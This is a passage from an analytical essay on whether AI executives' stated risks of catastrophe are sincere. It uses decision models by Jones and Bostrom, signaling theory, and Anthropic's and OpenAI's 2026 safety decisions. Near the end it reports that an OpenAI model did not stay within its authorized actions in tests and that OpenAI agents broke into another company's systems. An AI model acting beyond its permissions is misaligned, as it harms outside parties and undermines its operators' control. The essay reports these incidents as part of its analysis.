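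The model also gives reason to doubt that money is the motive. Jones points out that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. For an executive who already consumes 100 times the US average and has a γ of 2, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 0.07 percent, even if the reward is infinite consumption. A very rich man who accepts a 10 percent chance of dying to become richer either has an unusual γ, close to 1, or wants money for something other than spending it, such as power or winning.

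Jones says his model leaves out several things, including society's options to invest in research that makes AI safer or to wait until the risk is as low as it will get. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people would consider the first worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to let society pause for safety work. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause is best under certain settings.

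### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers whether to delay developing superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, because everyone now alive will die fairly soon if nothing changes. He rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. He adopts a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of existing people.

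His simplest model is the life-years calculation from the last row of the first table. People have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then increase life expectancy if the chance of extinction was below 97 percent.

This figure applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom goes on to suppose that safety research cuts the risk by some proportion each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. His formula implies that society should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

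(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. If research achieves nothing, this gives 97 percent. If research cuts the risk by a tenth every year, it gives about 19 percent, and if research halves the risk every year, it gives 3.4 percent. An executive who holds Bostrom's values and thinks that safety research works well should therefore reject a 10 percent risk today, though he should accept it if he thinks research is nearly useless.

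Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could help greatly, which is close to the first position. If he also believes the risk is 25 percent, slowing down, as he now proposes, would be the right choice even under a theory in which only existing people count.

Bostrom's death rate probably makes waiting look worse than it is. He sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 percent, which gives people another 40 years on average if the rate stays constant. But he also reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or just under 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than his model assumes. With a death rate of 1 percent, which allows for some aging, and research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the acceptable risk at launch drops from 19 percent to 8 percent.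 If the risk started at 20 percent, society should then wait more than eight years, rather than the eight months in Bostrom's table.

Among his other refinements, discounting the future by 3 percent a year usually favors a later launch, while the prospect of a much better as well as longer life after superintelligence favors an earlier one. He also thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so a pause just before deployment would be worth more than one today. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. An executive with these values could race sincerely, but he would have to plan to pause shortly before deployment.

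Bostrom adds that the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want it sooner. The heads of AI firms are rich, and most have decades ahead of them. If they cared only about themselves, they should be more willing to wait than most people, unless they expected their firms' success to bring them something that nobody else would get.

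### Objections to the surgery comparison

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and it drew heavy criticism. Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than healthy years. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka argued that the choice of ethical theory settles the answer in advance, because if only the present generation counts, and only AI can make it nearly immortal, then it should gamble almost everything. He added that earlier generations following the same rule would have staked humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality, and that we would probably not be here.

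Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complicated morality and thinks it's worth working out what that part implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on people alive today than on distant generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and he is right that accepting the 97 percent figure requires something close to indifference.

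Treating a chance of death for everyone as equivalent to certain death for some also creates a problem. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, his simplest model implies that it would be acceptable to kill 96 percent of people for certain so that the other 4 percent could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Either the model is also wrong about risk, or certain death for some raises a fairness problem that a shared risk doesn't, since a shared risk gives everyone the same chance.

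Another commenter thought Bostrom had overlooked outcomes worse than death. If powerful people succeeded in making AI obey them, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including even a small chance of that in the calculation would lower the acceptable risk, and by a lot if the servitude lasted for centuries.

In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be in more of a hurry than most people. His reaction shows that age and self-interest may be poor predictors of what a person wants.

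Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized Bostrom's paper in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). The summary shows that he knows the case for accepting a high risk, but it doesn't establish that he agrees with it.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's most influential work on this subject supports the opposite conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what would be lost through delay if all possible future lives counted. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. A utilitarian who wanted as many happy lives as possible would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

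Bostrom concludes the opposite, that this kind of utilitarian should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades, so delay would forfeit only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

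An executive with these values could still launch at a 25 percent risk if waiting would never make AI safer and humanity could not reach the stars without it. But if he expected a ten-year delay to lower the risk by even a hundredth of a percentage point, he should want the delay. To keep racing coherently, he would have to believe that slowing down would raise the total risk, perhaps because someone worse would launch first.

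The conclusion doesn't depend much on whether humans will ever settle other stars, which critics doubt. If humanity could survive for only a million years on Earth, one percentage point would still be worth 10,000 years of delay. If it had only a thousand years left, a percentage point would be worth ten years. A deeper objection is that failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. One commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper noted that most moral philosophers don't put the far future first. The commenter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is evidence against the idea that most people share Bostrom's 2003 values, although it can't show that those values are mistaken.

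Jones finds that concern for the future can also justify an enormous risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving future people more weight lowers his cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. This is compatible with Bostrom's view because they consider different choices. Jones assumes society must take AI now or never have its benefits. A society that cared about the future that much would wait if it could have the same benefits fifty years later at a much lower risk.

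It therefore matters whose interests an executive counts. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. He concluded from this that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish developers might respond to a safer design by launching sooner.

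### What executives say they want

The calculations show which values would fit the conduct. To find out whether an executive has those values, an observer has to look at what he has said and done, and remember that he has an incentive to make his motives sound good.

Amodei has said more about wanting to rescue people who are dying now than about any other motive. His father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long fight with a rare illness. Within four years, a medical breakthrough made the disease, which had killed half of its patients, 95 percent curable, according to his interview with Big Technology (2025). He told the interviewer that he gets really angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. "I understand the benefit of this technology," he said. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei mentions his father's death again and adds that he survived an early-stage cancer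 that was untreatable fifty years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

There is good evidence that Dario Amodei cared about getting cures sooner before he had a company to defend. After his father died, he switched his graduate work from theoretical physics to biology. He later studied proteins around tumors at Stanford, and has said he turned to AI because the problems of biology seemed "beyond human scale" for unaided researchers. He didn't take his first job in AI until November 2014. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, told Big Technology how much the timing of the cure for his father's illness meant to him. But none of this shows how many percentage points of extinction risk he would accept to get cures sooner.

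Even if AI ended all deaths the day it arrived, getting it one year earlier would save about 62 million people, or 0.8 percent of humanity. A 25 percent chance of extinction means two billion expected deaths, as many as now occur in 32 years. Someone whose only goal was to save as many living people as possible should therefore accept a year's delay if it would cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Although the wish to rescue the dying is a strong reason to build AI eventually, it is a weak reason to rush if a little more time would make AI much safer.

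**Preventing authoritarian control.** Amodei's worry about leaving AI to authoritarian powers changes the calculation by making it worse to stop. Suppose an executive considers extinction 20 times as bad as success is good. Under the break-even rule he should build only if the risk is below about 5 percent. Now suppose he thinks that stopping would bring a 40 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship, which he considers half as bad as extinction. If success is worth 1, stopping is worth −0.4 × 10 = −4, so he should build when

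(1 − p) − 20p > −4, or p < 5/21, which is about 24 percent

This executive dreads extinction, but his values come close to justifying a risk as high as Amodei's figure. His case depends on believing that building AI would prevent the dictatorship, that the dictator's own AI would pose no danger of extinction, and that nobody in his own country would use the technology to take control. Each of these beliefs could easily be false, and an observer can question them without doubting his sincerity.

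**Welcoming AI successors.** Some critics of the industry claim that a significant minority of AI researchers would not mind human extinction if thriving digital minds took our place. For someone with that view, that kind of extinction is a much smaller loss and may even be a gain. If he thought a world of AI minds was better than a world without advanced AI, he would build at any probability of extinction, even if he considered the world of AI minds only half as good as a successful human future. He could honestly give a figure of 25 percent without fear. But Amodei described that outcome as things going "really, really badly," which someone with this view would be unlikely to do. The benefits Amodei lists, such as cures, abundance and freedom, are all benefits to people. Because this value is unusual and damaging, an observer would need an executive's own words to attribute it to him.

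Some people might accept the risk in order to take part in history. Bostrom acknowledges that some might want to speed up AI for "glory, profit, influence," and that those who take part in a successful launch might gain more than their share of the glory and profit. Someone who wants the credit must build the technology himself, so that desire gives him no reason to step aside for a safer rival. Someone who only wants to live to see superintelligence doesn't mind who builds it, but every year of delay makes it more likely that he will miss it. He might accept a considerable risk late in life, as an old man might book a dangerous trip he has always wanted to take.

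An ambition for scientific glory is harder to document than Amodei's wish for cures, because few people boast about it. Michael Berry, who ran the laboratory where Amodei did his doctoral work, remembers him as "kind of a proud person" who was used to praise. Amodei says the dot-com boom didn't interest him as a teenager because he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth." Both remarks fit such an ambition, but they are weak evidence for it because ordinary curiosity and a gifted student's self-confidence could also explain them.

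An executive may hold several of these values, and even weak ones can add up. Someone who hopes for ten more years of life, grieves for a parent, distrusts China's government and wants to be remembered might accept a risk that none of those reasons would justify alone. He may not know which reason matters most to him.

### A coherent gamble can still be wrong

Suppose an executive puts the risk at 25 percent, his values justify taking it, and his arithmetic is correct. His decision is then *coherent*, meaning that it fits his own beliefs and goals. It might still not be *permissible*, because eight billion other people would bear the risk and he has not asked them.

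A patient may choose an operation with a one in four chance of killing him, but a surgeon may not perform it against the patient's will, even if it would lengthen his life on average. Kulveit similarly objected that Bostrom's paper leaves the decision to a planner and gives no place to the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that somebody can analyze the trade-offs without settling who ought to decide. That is a fair defense for a philosopher writing a paper, but an executive can't use it because he is making the decision.

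A 10 percent chance of killing everyone is far larger than the risks people routinely impose on one another, which he might cite in reply. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking each one's permission, but the risk from any one driver is tiny, most people benefit from the system of roads, and voters can change its rules. The benefits of an early launch would also be uneven, since a sick 80-year-old might gain from it, while for a healthy child the risk would far outweigh the benefit.

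A better reply is that stopping also harms people without their consent. If AI could have cured a disease, patients who die of it during a pause did not agree to wait, so no choice the executive makes can have everyone's consent. But many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save him. Even those who see no difference have a reason to let governments or voters make the choice, because the executive's own wealth and reputation depend on it. Amodei accepts part of this when he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used," though that does not include a say in whether companies build it.

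Whether the gamble is permissible has almost no bearing on whether the executive believes what he says about the risk. People knowingly take wrongful risks with others' lives, as drunk drivers do, and an executive may not think his gamble is wrong. So finding it monstrous to build under a 25 percent chance of catastrophe is not a good reason to conclude that he can't mean the number, though people often do. His conduct counts against his sincerity only if he accepts the moral rule he is breaking. If he had said, before he had a company, that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent, his decision to build would be some evidence that he thinks the risk is small.

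## Telling cheap talk from costly signals

The calculations about values assumed that an executive's stated risk estimate was sincere. Economists and political scientists have a theory of when an observer should assume this. It distinguishes *cheap talk*, a statement that requires no direct sacrifice from the speaker and commits them to nothing, from a *costly signal*, an act that is informative because it would require a greater sacrifice from someone without the trait it is meant to show. A p(doom) given on stage is cheap talk, while holding back a product might be a costly signal, depending on what the executive gives up and gets in return.

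### Why an expensive act can inform

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained why employers would pay more to people with a degree even if their studies had taught them nothing useful. He argued that able people find studying easier. If the extra pay is worth the effort of getting a degree for them but not for everyone else, only able people will get one, and employers can use it to recognize them.

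The same reasoning applies to an executive who claims to fear a catastrophe. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to him, because it brings him recruits or the trust of legislators. He can back up his claim with an act such as delaying a product, which would cost him 6 if he does fear the catastrophe and 14 if he doesn't.

Believer: 10 − 6 = 4

Non-believer: 10 − 14 = −4

Only the believer gains by acting, so the act identifies him. Spence's separating condition is that the value of being believed, here 10, lies between the believer's cost of 6 and the pretender's cost of 14. If being believed were worth only 5, neither man would act, and if it were worth 20, both would, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. A very costly act can therefore be uninformative, either because it costs a pretender no more than a believer or because the reward is large enough to cover the pretender's costs.

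Observers seldom know how large the reward is. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, 70 percent of believers would act (those for whom it exceeds 6), and so would 30 percent of non-believers. A believer is then 2.3 times as likely to act as a non-believer, a figure called the *likelihood ratio*. This makes the act useful evidence of belief, but much weaker than proof. Someone who had thought the executive equally likely to be either should now be 70 percent confident that he is a believer.

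### When cheap talk still informs

A statement can also be informative when the speaker gives up nothing to make it. If a hiker coming down a trail says the bridge ahead is out, other hikers believe her because she has no reason to mislead them. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

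Their best-known example can be told about an executive and a regulator. The danger of AI lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with every point equally likely, and only the executive knows where. The regulator wants a response that matches the danger. The executive wants one that is stronger by 0.1, perhaps because strict rules would burden his competitors. He can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the regulator believed him he would add 0.1 to it. But he can credibly choose between two vague messages:

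- "Mild" means that the danger is below 0.3. The regulator responds at the middle of that range, 0.15.
- "Serious" means that it is above 0.3, and the regulator responds at 0.65.

If the danger is exactly 0.3, the executive wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two available. He prefers the mild response when the danger is lower and the serious one when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. If his bias grows to 0.25, no message is credible.

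Now suppose he wants a response weaker by 0.1. The boundary moves up to 0.7, and he will say "serious" only if the danger is in the top 30 percent of the scale. The same warning therefore conveys more when it comes from someone who would rather not be regulated. To use this, the regulator has to know whether the executive wants a stronger or weaker response, and roughly by how much.

A statement's credibility also depends on who hears it. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a public statement can be more credible than a private one, because a lie that helps the speaker with one listener may hurt him with another. For example, an executive who wants to alarm legislators and keep investors calm can't do both in a single interview.

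### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can try to convince an enemy that it will fight. It *sinks costs* when it spends something it can't get back, for example by moving troops to a border. It *ties its hands* when it makes a public threat, which does it no harm unless it backs down and is humiliated. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely because they can no longer back down.

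A public promise ties a company's hands only if somebody will punish the company for breaking it. Anthropic's record with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply to increasingly dangerous models, shows how weak that punishment can be. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of danger before it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully meeting that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had since defined the dangerous capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the promised warning-sign tests were still missing.

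*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes how the company went further in the 2026 version and withdrew its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while careless ones continued. That may be true, but a company could give the same reason whenever a promise becomes hard to keep. Investors didn't punish the change enough to prevent the largest share offering on record later that year.

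Conditional promises cost even less. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic proposed slowing down only if its rivals verifiably did the same. The expected cost of such an offer is the cost of slowing down multiplied by the chance that the rivals accept. If slowing down would cost 100 and the chance is 2 percent, the expected cost is 2, which plenty of people who don't fear AI would accept for a good reputation.

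*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. It added two categories to Fearon's. *Installment costs* are incurred over time, such as by submitting to continuing verification. *Reducible costs* are incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them later, as with investment in interpretable models. One case study describes Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a credible sign of restraint. The report also says that ChatGPT's release, and the rush it set off among competitors, overshadowed the careful safety documentation OpenAI published with GPT-4. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman objected to the passage shortly before the board briefly removed him in November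 2023.

Dario Amodei cites the same delay in his defense. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the host raised the cynic's view that Anthropic's mission is all marketing. Amodei replied that the company had held Claude back for roughly six months, with "real commercial consequences," and had funded research into the inner workings of AI models for years before that research had any commercial value.

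The delay looks more costly in hindsight than it did at the time, because hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to be such a success. A sacrifice shows only what the person expected to lose. If Anthropic's founders thought they had a 5 percent chance of a windfall worth 100, they knowingly gave up an expected 5. The research is better evidence in this respect, because they knew what they were spending on it each year. But it also attracted scientists, which offset part of the cost.

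### What a costly precaution reveals

A delay costs a company the same revenue whether or not its chief executive believes in the risk. So why would the delay cost a believer only 6 and a non-believer 14?

Suppose the lost revenue, R, is 14. The non-believer gets no safety in return, so his cost is the full 14. The believer thinks the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by some amount, Δ. That is worth Δ × (G + L) to him, where G and L are his gain from success and his loss from catastrophe, as in the break-even rule. If this comes to 8, the delay costs him 14 − 8 = 6. Writing V for the value of being believed, he will delay if

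V + Δ × (G + L) > R

An observer who sees the delay learns that Δ × (G + L) was greater than R − V, which is 4 with these numbers. The observer can't separate Δ, the fall in risk, from G + L, how much the executive cares. The executive's credence in catastrophe doesn't appear in the formula.

| | Credence in catastrophe | Fall in risk from delay (Δ) | G + L | Δ × (G + L) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
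| First executive | 25% | none | 10,000 | 0 | carries on |
| Second executive | 25% | 1 percentage point | 800 | 8 | delays |
| Third executive | 2% | 0.1 percentage points | 8,000 | 8 | delays |

The first executive is as frightened as the second and has more at stake, but he acts as if he were unafraid because he thinks the delay is futile. The third puts the danger at less than a tenth of the second's figure, yet he acts the same way as the second.

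The delay does put a lower bound on the executive's credence, because no precaution can remove more risk than there is. If an observer knew that G + L was 800 and R − V was 4, the delay would show that Δ was above 0.5 percentage points and therefore that the executive's credence was above 0.5 percent. An observer who knows the executive's values can infer an upper bound on credence from the decision to build and a lower bound from an expensive precaution. The lower bound will usually be low, because someone who cares enormously about human survival would make a large sacrifice to remove a very small risk.

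Any ordinary business benefit from the precaution weakens the evidence further. Suppose the delay also gives the company time to prevent a theft, and preventing it is worth 5 to the company. The non-believer's cost falls to 14 − 5 = 9, which is less than the 10 he gains by being believed. He therefore delays too, and the delay no longer distinguishes him from a believer.

### The marketing theory

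Both theories of signalling depend on what an executive gains by being believed. According to the marketing theory, he gains a lot. In the version skeptics gave after Evan Hubinger's post, talk of extinction attracts investors and brings regulation that only big firms can afford. It may also attract ambitious engineers who want to work on powerful technology.

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from Tech Trenches, a blog by a programmer who uses Anthropic's products, supports the theory with dates. Amodei published his first essay on pacing ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his second eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The June report on self-improving AI appeared three days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public.

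A warning's closeness to company news proves little, because Anthropic makes news so often. Between 12 September and 30 November 2026, it released models on two dates, published its prospectus and listed its shares. Of those 80 days, 69 fell within eleven days of one of these four events, so a warning issued on a random day in that period would have had an 86 percent chance of falling that close to one.

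The biggest sellers of AI don't use fear to promote it, which is a common rebuttal to the claim that fear sells AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that AI is much more likely to save us than to destroy us. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most AI chips, told *The New Yorker* the same year that he had never worried about the technology. But AI labs could still be using fear to sell, because their incentives are different. Amazon and Nvidia already had large businesses to protect, while a young lab that needs billions of dollars has more to gain by promising something without precedent.

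Anthropic's S-1 prospectus is a better test because the company wrote it for people deciding whether to buy its shares. If talk of extinction attracts investors, the company should have emphasized it there. Newspapers did find plenty to quote, including the statement that AI could pose "existential risks to humanity," but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. A company would write this way if it thought the subject worried investors.

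Some investors are worried. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the analyst Trevor Noren says that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether Anthropic can grow, and that small investors have every reason to question its path. Customers may be nervous too, and two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Warnings can also hurt a company politically. Anthropic's views on safety had already drawn it into a feud with the White House in 2025.

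A company can profit from a reputation for being safe, which is different from a reputation for making something dangerous. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI, but admitted that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). So the company may profit from its precautions even if it loses business by frightening people, which makes its precautions weaker evidence of its views on risk and its warnings somewhat stronger evidence.

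The evidence on regulation is mixed. Tech Trenches argues that a company with $81 billion from its share offering can easily afford testing, resident evaluators and compulsory waiting periods, while these requirements would hurt a smaller lab trying to reach the frontier. But the draft bill that Anthropic was privately promoting in Congress, which Politico reported in October, was much milder than Amodei's public proposals. Under the draft, as Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only if the danger was immediate and threatened losses above $1 billion or death or serious injury for over 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead said after the leak that the company would revise that part.

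The leak counts against the idea that Anthropic frightens legislators to get heavy rules that crush its competitors. It fits a company that wants credit for demanding regulation but would prefer little of it, or one that asked for as little as it thought Congress might pass. Under either reading, Amodei leans toward a weaker response than he calls for in public, and an observer learns more from his private requests to legislators than from his essays.

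### Liability for false statements

Lying in a prospectus can be expensive. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The chief executive must sign the prospectus and may be personally liable unless he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true.

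This is close to an ideal costly signal, because the penalty falls mainly on liars. If a false claim carries a 20 percent chance of a penalty of 70, it costs the liar 14 on average, while an honest speaker making the same claim pays little more than lawyers' fees. The law also covers statements of belief to some extent. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sentence beginning "we believe" can be a false statement if the speaker doesn't hold the belief. It is hard to prove what a speaker believed, though a court can order a company to hand over its internal messages.

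However, companies are liable mostly for the dangers they leave out. Shareholders sue when a company hid a danger and its shares fell, but not because a listed catastrophe failed to happen. A careful lawyer will therefore include extinction whether or not the chief executive ever thinks about it. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that Securities and Exchange Commission staff may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks or substantiate its claims, which can also lengthen the list.

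The law can't fully explain Anthropic's list of risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed under the same rules, and 38 of its filing's 277 pages covered risks. In Anthropic's filing, 93 of 335 pages did, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and internet access, so AI is a smaller part of what its investors are buying.

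The most informative parts of a prospectus are specific claims about what the company has done, because a court could check them. One such claim by Anthropic was about a delay.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He added that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety and security work was not satisfactory by January.

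Anthropic mainly gave up time. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial in a race" between companies only a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees, many from the teams that train models, to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The second group is roughly 2 percent of the company's approximately 5,300 employees, though it includes some team leaders.

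Outsiders can only guess at the lost revenue. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter were $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, postponing it by six weeks cost a little under $0.8 billion. Anthropic, which had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, could easily afford that.

The loss could be much larger, because new models drive the company's growth. More than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Sales grew by 45 percent in the third quarter. If that growth continued and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, sales at any later date would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay.

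**What outsiders can verify.** Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay in its S-1 on 26 October. It wrote in the section on risks that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches quotes the filing as saying that the company had "recently" chosen to do so "for more than a month." NDTV's headline is misleading, since pretraining was not due to begin until November.

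The earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible. Even Tech Trenches, which considers the announcement a marketing exercise, accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure also shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the headlines of 30 November. But in October the filing was evidence only of a decision, because the delay had not yet started. Even on the day of the essay, no more than 29 of the promised 42 days had passed. The rest was still a promise, but Amodei made it as head of a listed company, and US law prohibits knowingly misleading investors in an essay as well as in a prospectus.

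Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether January was always the planned date, or whether the company keeps to the 14-day wait. Amodei says an evaluator could judge which work the wait covers, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will check or publish a log. Evaluators from the nonprofit METR, who worked inside Anthropic from August to October, might be able to confirm the original schedule, and their confirmation would be stronger evidence than the company's own statement.

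Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The pretraining delay affected a model that customers would not have seen for months. But Anthropic also held back some finished work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. Those decisions could cost it sales sooner than the pretraining delay would.

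The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier lab. Reuters reads the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. A sincere executive might well choose the same two periods, because he would lose ground to his rivals by waiting longer than they do, but not if they all had to wait. An executive who wanted to make an easy gesture now and doubted that Congress would ever pass the law might also choose them.

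Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45, but the rise is poor evidence that investors were rewarding the delay. If they were, the delay cost shareholders nothing, and there was no sacrifice for an observer to interpret. The delay had been public for five weeks, so the price should already have reflected it. Amodei's essay also contained proposals for legislation, and the stock was volatile, having dipped below its offering price of $83 the week before. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced funds that track them to buy. The shares were up about 7 percent in the morning, 10 percent when Reuters reported in the early afternoon, and 15.9 percent at the close. Index buying would produce that pattern, though the pattern doesn't show how much of the rise the funds caused.

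The biggest difficulty in inferring beliefs from the delay is Anthropic's stated reasons for it. In the S-1, Anthropic gave the purpose as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and other intellectual property from theft. A month later Amodei also gave improved alignment as a reason. A chief executive who thought AI perfectly safe would still want to protect his company's most valuable asset from theft. He would also be glad to have found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws, as Amodei says Anthropic did. The business benefit may therefore have offset much of the delay's cost, as in the example where a non-believer's cost fell from 14 to 9.

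So the delay is modest evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect more safety and security work to be worth a few weeks of their lead. It is hardly any evidence about whether Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent or 5 percent, because at either number someone with ordinary concern for other people would give up six weeks if he thought the delay would help.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points." A long record of sacrifices would be more persuasive than a single one, because someone feigning concern would have to keep making them. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed. By his account, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and in other cases has little choice because of outside pressure. If an executive had no alternative, his act isn't evidence of what he fears.

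### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI made what looks like a bigger sacrifice that autumn. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI had already paid to develop it and was weeks away from selling it, so the lost revenue was closer and more certain than Anthropic's. The news also appeared in a newspaper rather than an essay by the chief executive, so self-promotion is a less obvious motive, although OpenAI may have supplied the story.

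The decision is probably weaker evidence, however, of a fear of catastrophe. Customers don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems only two months before. One more incident could have brought lawsuits and new laws. Even an executive who considered talk of extinction absurd would have had good commercial reasons to hold the model back. The sacrifice may also have been brief, because by late October Mowshowitz was already expecting a version 6.2.

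OpenAI risked much less with its statement of 30 November, which Altman and Greg Brockman signed and which was published on the same day as Amodei's essay. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other labs to make the same commitment. The statement named no threshold, date or enforcer, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken its word.

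Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's own share offering, for which the company had filed confidentially in June, is harder to classify. The Los Angeles Times attributes his reluctance to mounting safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic. If the first account is right, Altman postponed access to an enormous amount of money because of the danger, but if the second is right, he let a competitor test the market first, as any prudent executive might.

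## Separating the chief executive from the firm

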